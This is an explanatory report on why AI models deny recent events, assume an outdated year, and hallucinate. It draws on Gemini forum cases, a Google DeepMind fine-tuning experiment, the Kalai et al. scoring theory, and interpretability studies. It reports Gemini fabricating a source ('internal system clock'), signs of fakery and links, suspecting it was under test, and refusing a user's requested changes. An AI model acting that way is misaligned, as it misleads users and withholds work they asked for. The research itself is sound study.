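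*LiveBrowseComp* is a new set of 335 puzzles for which memory should be of little use, because each depends on a fact published within the previous 90 days and the researchers left out world-famous events. Without search, all the models they tested scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 percentage points below their scores on BrowseComp, the older set of puzzles that BrowseComp-Plus is based on. People solved about the same share of both sets, 31% and 30%, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores. Much of their success on the older puzzles probably depended on having a good guess before they searched.

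A model is unlikely to guess correctly what something as new as Trolley Heron is. If it assumes the name refers to a wildlife rescue, it may search for rescued herons, find some, and never try the words that would lead to the meme.

### From stale answers to false denials

A model that relies on outdated information despite newer evidence can give a stale answer, a false denial, or both in one reply. For example, ChatGPT repeated an old forecast for the iPhone 16 and so denied that the phone had come out.

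In the tests with changed facts, the cases most like false denials are the 43 facts about people who had died. A model that gives a stale answer about one of these treats a dead person as alive, as Grok did with Charlie Kirk. But most of the facts have an old value and a new one, such as Newcastle and Barcelona, and the snippets often contain both.

The rates for stale answers can't serve as estimates of how often models wrongly deny that something exists. Many old web pages name Newcastle as Gordon's club, but there is unlikely to be an old page stating that there is no Trolley Heron meme. A model might accept a forum thread about the meme more readily than a footballer's new club, because no old page contradicts the thread. It might also take the unfamiliar name as a sign that the thread is a joke, which is a different failure from not opening the thread. To measure false denials, researchers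 would have to ask models about new memes, make sure the search returned a page confirming each one, and count how often the models still denied that the meme existed.

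## Why do models take recent events for fiction?

A model can retrieve a news report, read its date and contents correctly, and still conclude that the report is satire, a simulation or a test. This error is best documented in Google's Gemini models, whose users can often read some of the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The error usually begins with a wrong assumption about the current date. If the model treats 2024 as the present, a report from 2026 seems to come from the future, and the model looks for an explanation.

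### Gemini and the current year

An early example is the April 2025 thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025) on Google's developer forum. A user was fixing a script with Gemini 2.5, and the model's reasoning described the 2025 dates in the script's output as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's computer. When the user said it was 3 April 2025, the reasoning listed four explanations: the user had made a typo, believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer set to the wrong date. It did not include the possibility that Gemini's own date was wrong. Gemini replied that the date was 3 April 2024, according to "my internal system clock". As another user pointed out, language models have no such clock, so Gemini had fabricated a source for the wrong date.

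The best-known case is from that November, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Business Ghana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Gemini's replies accused Karpathy of trickery for saying that the year was 2025. He gave it news articles, images and search results, but its replies called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini's replies accepted the date and apologised.

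Some doubt was reasonable in that conversation, because a model without search can't check a user's screenshots and people do fake them. But the material was real, so the model made up the signs of fakery it cited, just as models made up the reasons they gave in the public denials of news events.

Access to search does not always end the doubt. Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published excerpts from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro, which had search results in front of it:

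- Asked who leads the US Department of War, it found pages from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president. The reasoning said that this "screams alternate reality or satire to me".
- Asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as "fictional projections".
- Asked about the vice-president hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show from the White House, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing it. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning counted this as further evidence of a test.

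Google's AI Overviews have also got the year wrong. Android Authority (2025) reported one error in May 2025, which Google corrected within days. The following January, an overview was asked whether 2027 was next year and replied that 2026 was, according to Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026). These errors show that even a search product can assume an old date, although the overviews did not call anything fiction.

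### From the reasoning to the answer

Even so, Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always arrived at a reasonable answer. For example, it correctly named Pete Hegseth as the head of the Department of War. For the question about Kirk's show, its reasoning ended with a plan to treat the search results as "current reality" and add a disclaimer only if necessary. The disbelief therefore often stays in the reasoning, which many users never open, and mainly uses extra time and computing power. Kaufman gives no count, so "nearly always" is one regular user's impression.

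When Kaufman asked Gemini for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning treated the request as one for a "future forecast" written as current news. A model that follows such a plan could present a scheduled event as if it had already happened, although Kaufman doesn't report that Gemini did so.

In most of the accounts where the doubt spoiled the answer, the model probably had no search tool. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a forum user called raoul describes showing Gemini a picture of a log dated 2026. Gemini treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it and would not accept the changes raoul had asked for. In the April 2025 thread, another user describes checking a computer's date settings for a fault because the model kept responding that they were wrong.

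The doubt can also lead to fabrication. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding tool, Antigravity, offered to add links supporting some statements about a war. None of the links worked, because the model had made them up. It then explained that it had taken 2026 for the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links. The user suspected that Google had trained the coding model differently, but the app may have searched the web while the coding agent did not.

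Complaints like these don't show how common the problem is, and it is unclear how many of the public denials had the same cause. Perplexity's bot called the Kirk shooting a "hypothetical scenario", which resembles Gemini's reasoning, but nobody outside the company has seen how the bot reached that reply.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models published an experiment on where models' disbelief in recent events comes from. The paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The team wanted to know why unwanted behaviour often survives when developers remove the examples that display it.

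To measure disbelief, the team wrote 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document dated 2026. Another model then judged whether the reasoning or the answer in each attempt expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The score was the percentage of attempts that did. Because it includes doubts that appear in the reasoning but never reach the user, it is not a rate of false denials.

The team started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained. They took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared four sets of answers. Two older models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written the first set, which was already in Olmo's training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pre-trained model on each set.

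The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted the date, but the copy trained on Olmo's data did not. Training on Kimi's or GLM's answers gave a result similar to Olmo's. In random mixes of Gemini's answers and Olmo's data, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

Next, the team looked for the answers that mattered most, those that mentioned a date. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned one. The team changed the answers to these prompts separately from the answers to the other 9,266.

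| The 734 prompts with a date | The other 9,266 prompts | Disbelief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Almost as strong as with all of Gemini's answers |
| Removed | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Training on Gemini's answers to about 7% of the prompts was thus enough to produce the disbelief, and replacing those answers with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. Yet deleting the same prompts hardly helped. Google DeepMind thinks the date prompts teach the behaviour most strongly, but that a model trained on the rest of Gemini's answers still picks it up because it fits with them. The team could not tell whether those other answers contain milder doubts that the filter missed or lead the model to imitate a general character that includes such doubts.

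This result rules out the training cutoff as a complete explanation. All the copies of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pre-training and the same gap in their knowledge of recent events, so if that gap were enough to cause disbelief, every copy should have shown it. The cutoff still matters, because 2026 would not look strange to a model trained on plenty of text from that year, but post-training affects how the model responds to what looks strange.

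The disbelief is also present after supervised fine-tuning alone, before any training with rewards. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a companion post by the same Google DeepMind team, compares finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only this fine-tuning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on most of the safety tests. The team warns against extending that finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

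The experiment is also limited because the team retrained only one model, on prompts from one source, and calls its posts informal updates. It shows that Gemini's answers can pass the disbelief on to another Gemini model, but not how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired it. The problem may not be limited to Google's models. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of two of Google's open-weight Gemma models and one from the Chinese Qwen family, and reported that the Gemma models doubted the date, but "not much more than Qwen". The comment gives no figures, so it is only a hint that other developers' models share the behaviour.

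### What year does a model assume?

A model's answers about the date depend on more than where its training data ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured which year models treat as current, both by asking directly and by looking at verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", while "In 2060 there" makes "will" more likely. The researchers tried each year in turn and noted the first one for which present and future verbs together were more likely than past ones.

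In 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the year implied by verb tense was on average within ten months of the end of the training data. The year the models stated was far less stable. A small Olmo model's answers differed by decades depending on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, it always gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the model gave 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, it consistently gave 2021.

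They also stated the year in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They did this for every year from 1900 to 2250 and counted how often each measure exactly matched the stated year. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Stated year matched | Verb tense matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
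| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Several models therefore repeated the year from the prompt without error but used verb tenses that implied a different one. Something similar may have happened in Kaufman's tests, where Gemini had the date and still treated events from 2026 as hypothetical. But van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini or ask any model about the news. Most of their target years were also absurd, and shifting a model's assumed date forward by one or two years may be easier than shifting it to 1900 or 2250.

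Some models also give a training cutoff that is too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that models give with those that developers publish. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff. A model that treats the earlier date as the present would be even further behind the real date than if it used its actual cutoff.

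### Comparing the explanations

If a model assumes that the date is near its cutoff, later news will conflict with that assumption, but this doesn't explain why the model calls the news fictional. Gemini 3's knowledge mostly ends in January 2025, and Google released it that November. Every public conversation therefore took place more than nine months after the cutoff, so a later date should be the model's default assumption. Google DeepMind's results also show that an outdated year is not enough to cause these doubts. A copy of Gemini 3 Flash trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 did not express them, even though both models came out in early 2025 and their answers could not have taught it anything about 2026.

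Suspicion of being tested is prominent in Kaufman's excerpts, and it has some basis, since developers do test models with invented documents that can look just like real search results. One reader of Kaufman's post wondered whether the suspicion is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. These attacks often include strange claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to distrust such claims might also distrust strange news. This is plausible, but the reader offered no evidence.

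Other evidence suggests that the suspicion is more a result of the date mismatch than its cause. In its reasoning, Gemini's explanations have included typos, faulty clocks, fake images, satire and tests, but all these cases involved an unexpected date. Google DeepMind also identified 2,327 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping those answers affected disbelief no more than swapping the same number at random would have. However, a model did the sorting, and the category may be too broad for a good test, since it covers almost a quarter of ordinary prompts.

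The best-supported explanation for Gemini is that it learned from example answers how to respond to an unfamiliar date. It is less clear whether the answers that mention dates taught it to assume a particular year, as the shifted examples did in van Adrichem and colleagues' study, or to argue when a document gives a later year. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training a model on answers that assume the year is 2024 but readily accept a correction.

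### Stating the date, and newer models

A reply to raoul on Google's forum recommended putting the current date in the prompt. This is easy and gives the model information it otherwise lacks, but it does not reliably solve the problem. Raoul had already tried to explain that it was 2026, and in one of Kaufman's examples the date in the prompt made the suspicion worse.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when the supplied text contradicts that data, and suggests a stronger instruction that tells the model to treat the text as the only source of truth. This suits a developer who supplies trusted documents, but on the open web it could lead a model to accept horror fiction or a planted hoax as fact.

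Training may be a better place to fix the problem. Another reader of Kaufman's post suggested telling models during training that their knowledge will be months out of date and that search results will often surprise them. Nobody has reported testing this, but it fits Google DeepMind's finding that replacing the answers about dates worked and deleting them did not.

A later cutoff helps only partly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model card for a newer version, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but notes that in some subjects the model's knowledge may still end in January 2025, as in the Gemini 3 family. The model could then treat one recent event as familiar and another from the same month as impossible. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 4 Argon, with a card updated in October 2026, but the experiment and Kaufman's excerpts concern Gemini 3 models, so they don't show whether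 Gemini 4 still doubts the date.

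## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Post-training also affects what a model does when it has no information about a subject. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

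The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and builds on a September 2025 preprint from OpenAI, where three of its four authors worked. It argues that pre-training makes some false answers statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

The first part relies on an estimate devised by Alan Turing, now called the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates how likely the next draw from a large collection is to be something not yet in the sample. The estimate is the share of the sample that consists of items appearing exactly once. If that share is large, the sample has probably missed a lot, so the next draw is more likely to be new.

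Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps because the only source is an obituary. The rest concern people like Einstein, whose birthdays appear many times. Kalai and colleagues call the share of statements that appear only once, here 20%, the singleton rate. If someone asks about a birthday drawn in the same way as the training statements, there is about a 20% chance that the text does not contain it. The model can then only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it always gives a date, it will be wrong on about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions.

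These errors concern birthdays that are missing from the training text. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describes an ideal learner that remembers every date it has seen, even once, and still makes about this many errors. The proof uses the facts that appear once only to estimate how many are missing. Its main step is that a model's output cannot depend on a date that was never in its training text, so we can treat that date as if it were picked at random after training ended.

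The full theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so the bound is about 18% minus *δ*. With a million examples, the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as "at least 20%", which omits corrections that are small only when there is a lot of data.

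The last term, *δ*, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to its more confident responses with how often those responses occur in the training text. Pre-training pushes *δ* towards zero, since a mismatch means the model could predict the text better. This is why a pre-trained model doesn't always reply "I don't know". Doing so would avoid errors, but *δ* would be large because the training text usually gives a date.

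The theorem holds with at least 99% probability, under these conditions:

- Each question has one correct answer, and no pattern links it to the answers to other questions.
- The training text contains no false answers, though it may contain "I don't know", which counts as valid.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

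Real training data does not meet the last three conditions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to increase errors. They also acknowledge that rare facts are only one cause. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are usually listed in many places, such as authors' websites and other works' bibliographies. They suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

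The same reasoning applies to memes. Suppose an old meme appears on only one page of the training text, and that page names the town where someone took the original photograph. An ideal learner would remember the town, though a real model might not, so the theorem does not predict an error here. But if half of the training statements about where memes came from concern memes mentioned only once, about half of new questions of this kind would concern memes missing from the text. A calibrated model that named a town for each of those memes would nearly always be wrong.

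The theorem does not cover Trolley Heron, because questions about something that appeared after the training cutoff do not come from the same distribution as the training data. But the model is still no better able to guess where the photograph came from.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining earns zero. A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right.

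"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, an abstention might earn 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might earn 5 or 6. Developers use benchmark scores when choosing training data, methods and models, so the scoring can influence a model even if the developer never trains it on the benchmark.

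Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5 mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining more often.

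The traditional remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (OpenAI's preprint gives it as 2, which is a mistake.) A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% confidence it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

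| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | With a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

### Telling the model what an error costs

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for choosing whether to answer at 30% confidence or only at 90%, and developers can't agree on which model is best. With an open rubric, one model can do well at every penalty by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high. They also propose adding such rubrics to the main benchmarks, since separate tests for hallucination get little attention.

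They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored each model with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell shows the average score per question without the method, then with it.

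| Model | Hidden scoring, no penalty | Hidden scoring, penalty of 1 | Stated scoring, no penalty | Stated scoring, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

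The first column shows why a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. It reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. When the scoring was stated, the method improved every model's score, with or without a penalty.

The results in the third column are less impressive than they look. When the prompt prohibited abstaining, the system used the second answer to pick the better of the two rather than to decide whether to abstain, so it is unsurprising that it did better than with a single attempt.

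Stating the penalty also helped without the extra method. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered normally, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This experiment changed the prompts and scoring for models that had already been trained. It shows that stated penalties would make one useful method look better on a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that developers would then produce models that hallucinate less in ordinary conversations.

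### Objections to the theory

A model with web search can look up a birthday, but according to OpenAI's preprint, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. An assistant that has searched for Trolley Heron and received ten pages about birds is in this position. This point supports the argument about scoring more than the bound on rare facts, which assumes that the model has only its training examples to go on and so does not apply when a search finds the missing fact.

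*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data make some baseline rate of hallucination inevitable, and that incentives then increase it. OpenAI's preprint argues that errors are inevitable only in pre-trained models. For example, a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that errors are avoidable in principle, but few people would want such an assistant. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of false ones.

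OpenAI's article argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, however large it is or however well it searches. It adds that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas one with a little knowledge must estimate how reliable its answer is.

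Kalai and colleagues concede two problems with their proposal. Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining is also crude. For example, "I found no page about this meme, but it may be too new" is more useful than "I don't know", yet both would count as abstentions.

The claim that the scoring causes the guessing is also unproven. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that the theory attributes guessing to both lack of knowledge and incentives but does not separate the two experimentally. Naboulsi tried to separate them by asking twelve open-weight model versions for citations in law, science and medicine. The versions came from different stages of training, including some from before post-training. A third of the 900 questions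 had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source.

In Naboulsi's experiments, post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking explicitly for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the three original pre-trained ones. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone can't explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, without information about whether they were real. It rated the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations.

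These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. However, Naboulsi predicted before collecting any data that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest. This did not happen, even after three more model versions were added. The other results could simply reflect instruction-following, since post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and these users asked for citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would require training copies of the same model with different rewards.

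Human ratings, like test scores, may reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes how developers train models on these ratings and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that preference.

### Is "it does not exist" also a guess?

Kalai and colleagues write about invented answers, so extending their theory to false denials is an inference, but their argument about scoring extends easily. Suppose a test asks whether Trolley Heron is a real meme, and the model's confidence that it is real is only 30%. If the test doesn't penalize errors, "no" scores 0.7 points on average, "yes" scores 0.3 and "I don't know" scores nothing, so the scoring rewards a flat denial.

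On a yes-or-no question, a penalty of one point per error can never make abstaining the better choice, because one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right. In the example, "no" would still earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 3, it would earn 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. A test that subtracts one point per error could therefore discourage invented birthdays but not false denials.

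Even a heavy penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 95% confident that the United States has not captured Nicolás Maduro, because nothing in its training data suggests otherwise, it should deny the raid even when an error loses 9 points. The overconfidence in the SimpleQA experiment suggests this is a real concern, although those questions did not test denials of recent events.

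The choice of questions in a hallucination test can also reward false denials. Some tests ask about invented things and give credit when the model points out that they do not exist. If 90% of the names in such a test are invented, a model that denies everything unfamiliar will score 90%, even though the same behaviour leads it to deny that real new memes exist. The test would need about as many real but obscure items as invented ones to reveal the problem.

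The bound on rare facts does not extend to denials. A question with two possible answers has only one wrong answer, so *m* is 1 and the bound subtracts 2/1, or 200 percentage points. The result is negative, so it sets no limit. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, including those with two options, but it assumes that the model can't abstain, and it concerns how well a type of model can separate right answers from wrong ones, not how rare a fact is. The rare-fact theory helps explain why a model would invent an origin for Trolley Heron, but not why it would deny that the meme exists.

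### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

The theory treats a model as a test-taker and doesn't describe what happens inside it. Researchers have also looked for internal signals that distinguish names the model has facts about from names it doesn't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such signals in two small Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers began with the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the numbers inside a model into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men* activated the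 first kind, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

The researchers next changed the strength of these features while the model was answering. When they boosted the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the altered model answered a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown that the unaltered model had declined. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

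These interventions show that the features causally affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads normally move facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer, and the "unknown" feature reduces how much these heads attend to the name.

The features came from the pre-trained model, but they also affected the post-trained version. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that already existed. This fits the view that a pre-trained model contains some information about the limits of its knowledge, and that later training determines how much its replies reflect that information.

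The 2025 Anthropic paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reached a related conclusion about Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie here's what really happens inside ChatGPT* explains, this model declines to answer by default when it is unsure. A group of "known entity" features switches that default off when the model recognises a name. The paper suggests that hallucinations often occur when these features switch it off by mistake. For example, a name might be familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model has no facts to answer with, so it makes something up.

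The most relevant of these results for recent content comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who tested models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, although a few of the titles may have been in the training data. A new meme's name might produce the same signal. But "Trolley Heron" consists of two ordinary words, and nobody has shown how the features respond to a new name made of familiar words.

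The "unknown" signal also can't distinguish a real meme the model has never encountered from one a user has just invented, so an accurate reply would be "I don't know this meme". If post-training has taught the model to answer unfamiliar names with "there is no such meme", the signal could lead it to deny that a real meme exists. This is also an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues counted replies that admitted a lack of information and did not study denials.

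### An abstention signal that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model answers even when it has a signal for missing knowledge. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families and had no search tool. One of the three question collections contains questions with no definite answer. The other two supply text that sometimes lacks the information needed, which resembles a search that has returned the wrong pages.

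Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word (or part of a word) that could come next. The researchers sorted these into two groups. The abstention group contains the openings of replies such as "Don't know" and "Insufficient evidence", and the commitment group contains everything else. They then defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

Δ(*x*) = (highest score in the commitment group) − (highest score in the abstention group).

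The model is inclined to answer if the margin is zero or more, and to abstain if it is negative. This prediction matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. Openings such as "No" and "In fact" belong to the commitment group, so a denial counts as an answer.

The margin did reflect whether a question was answerable. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models often contain information that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

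To find out why, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the model's other processing blocks, and looked for the parts that most affected the margin. These were typically about 5% of the parts. Some pushed the model towards answering and others towards abstaining, and those that pushed towards answering tended to come earlier. The push towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained correctly or answered wrongly. The margin then fell sharply when the model abstained correctly, but when it answered wrongly, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little to reverse the push towards answering.

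The researchers tested this account by strengthening each group of parts. Making the parts that favour abstaining up to three times as strong reduced wrong attempts at unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but it increased abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to about 42%. Even making them 1,000 times as strong did not eliminate the wrong attempts, whereas making the parts that favour answering ten times as strong almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. The push towards abstaining was therefore weaker than the push towards answering, and it also came later.

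The division into two groups is too simple, though, because removing the parts that favour answering made the models answer more often. They switched from abstaining to answering in 31.7% of cases and from answering to abstaining in only 3.4%. These parts apparently also carry information about which questions are answerable, and without it the models became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

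Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small add-on neural network that uses the contributions of these parts to decide whether the model should answer. Averaged over the ten models and three collections, it was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than using the model's own margin. A similar add-on trained on randomly chosen parts hardly improved on the margin, so adding a trained network does not by itself explain the gain. The add-on also improved decisions on two new collections of questions, and the approach worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

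Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, as needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. The researchers' other averages imply that an assistant using the add-on would still try to answer about 25% of the questions it should decline, down from about 30% without it.

The study examined finished models rather than their training, so it does not show whether this behaviour comes from the scoring that Kalai and colleagues blame. Comparing the same parts of a model before and after post-training would be one way to look for a connection. The study also did not include agents that can search again after a failed search, or the much larger models behind the leading assistants. Only the developers of those assistants could install such an add-on in them, because it needs access to the numbers inside the model.

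## How often do current systems make these errors?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI systems deny that real memes or forum threads exist. Researchers have measured related errors, such as wrong answers about the day's news and acceptance of false claims, and found error rates from 4% to 81%. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose and scored the questions.

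Existing tests ask models to explain memes. *MemeBench* (2026) collected 1,253 memes from Reddit, ImgFlip and the Chinese site Bilibili, and asked models to explain each picture. A model that is shown a meme is unlikely to deny that it exists. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked about popular phrases from the Chinese internet. The models could explain some of them but consistently struggled to say where they came from. These results suggest that models often get details about memes wrong, but they don't suggest that models deny the memes exist.

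### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on recent events. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's articles from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A model turned these into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and six chatbots with web search answered them, usually within a day of the articles' publication. One question asked at what stage doctors first detected the actor James Van Der Beek's bowel cancer.

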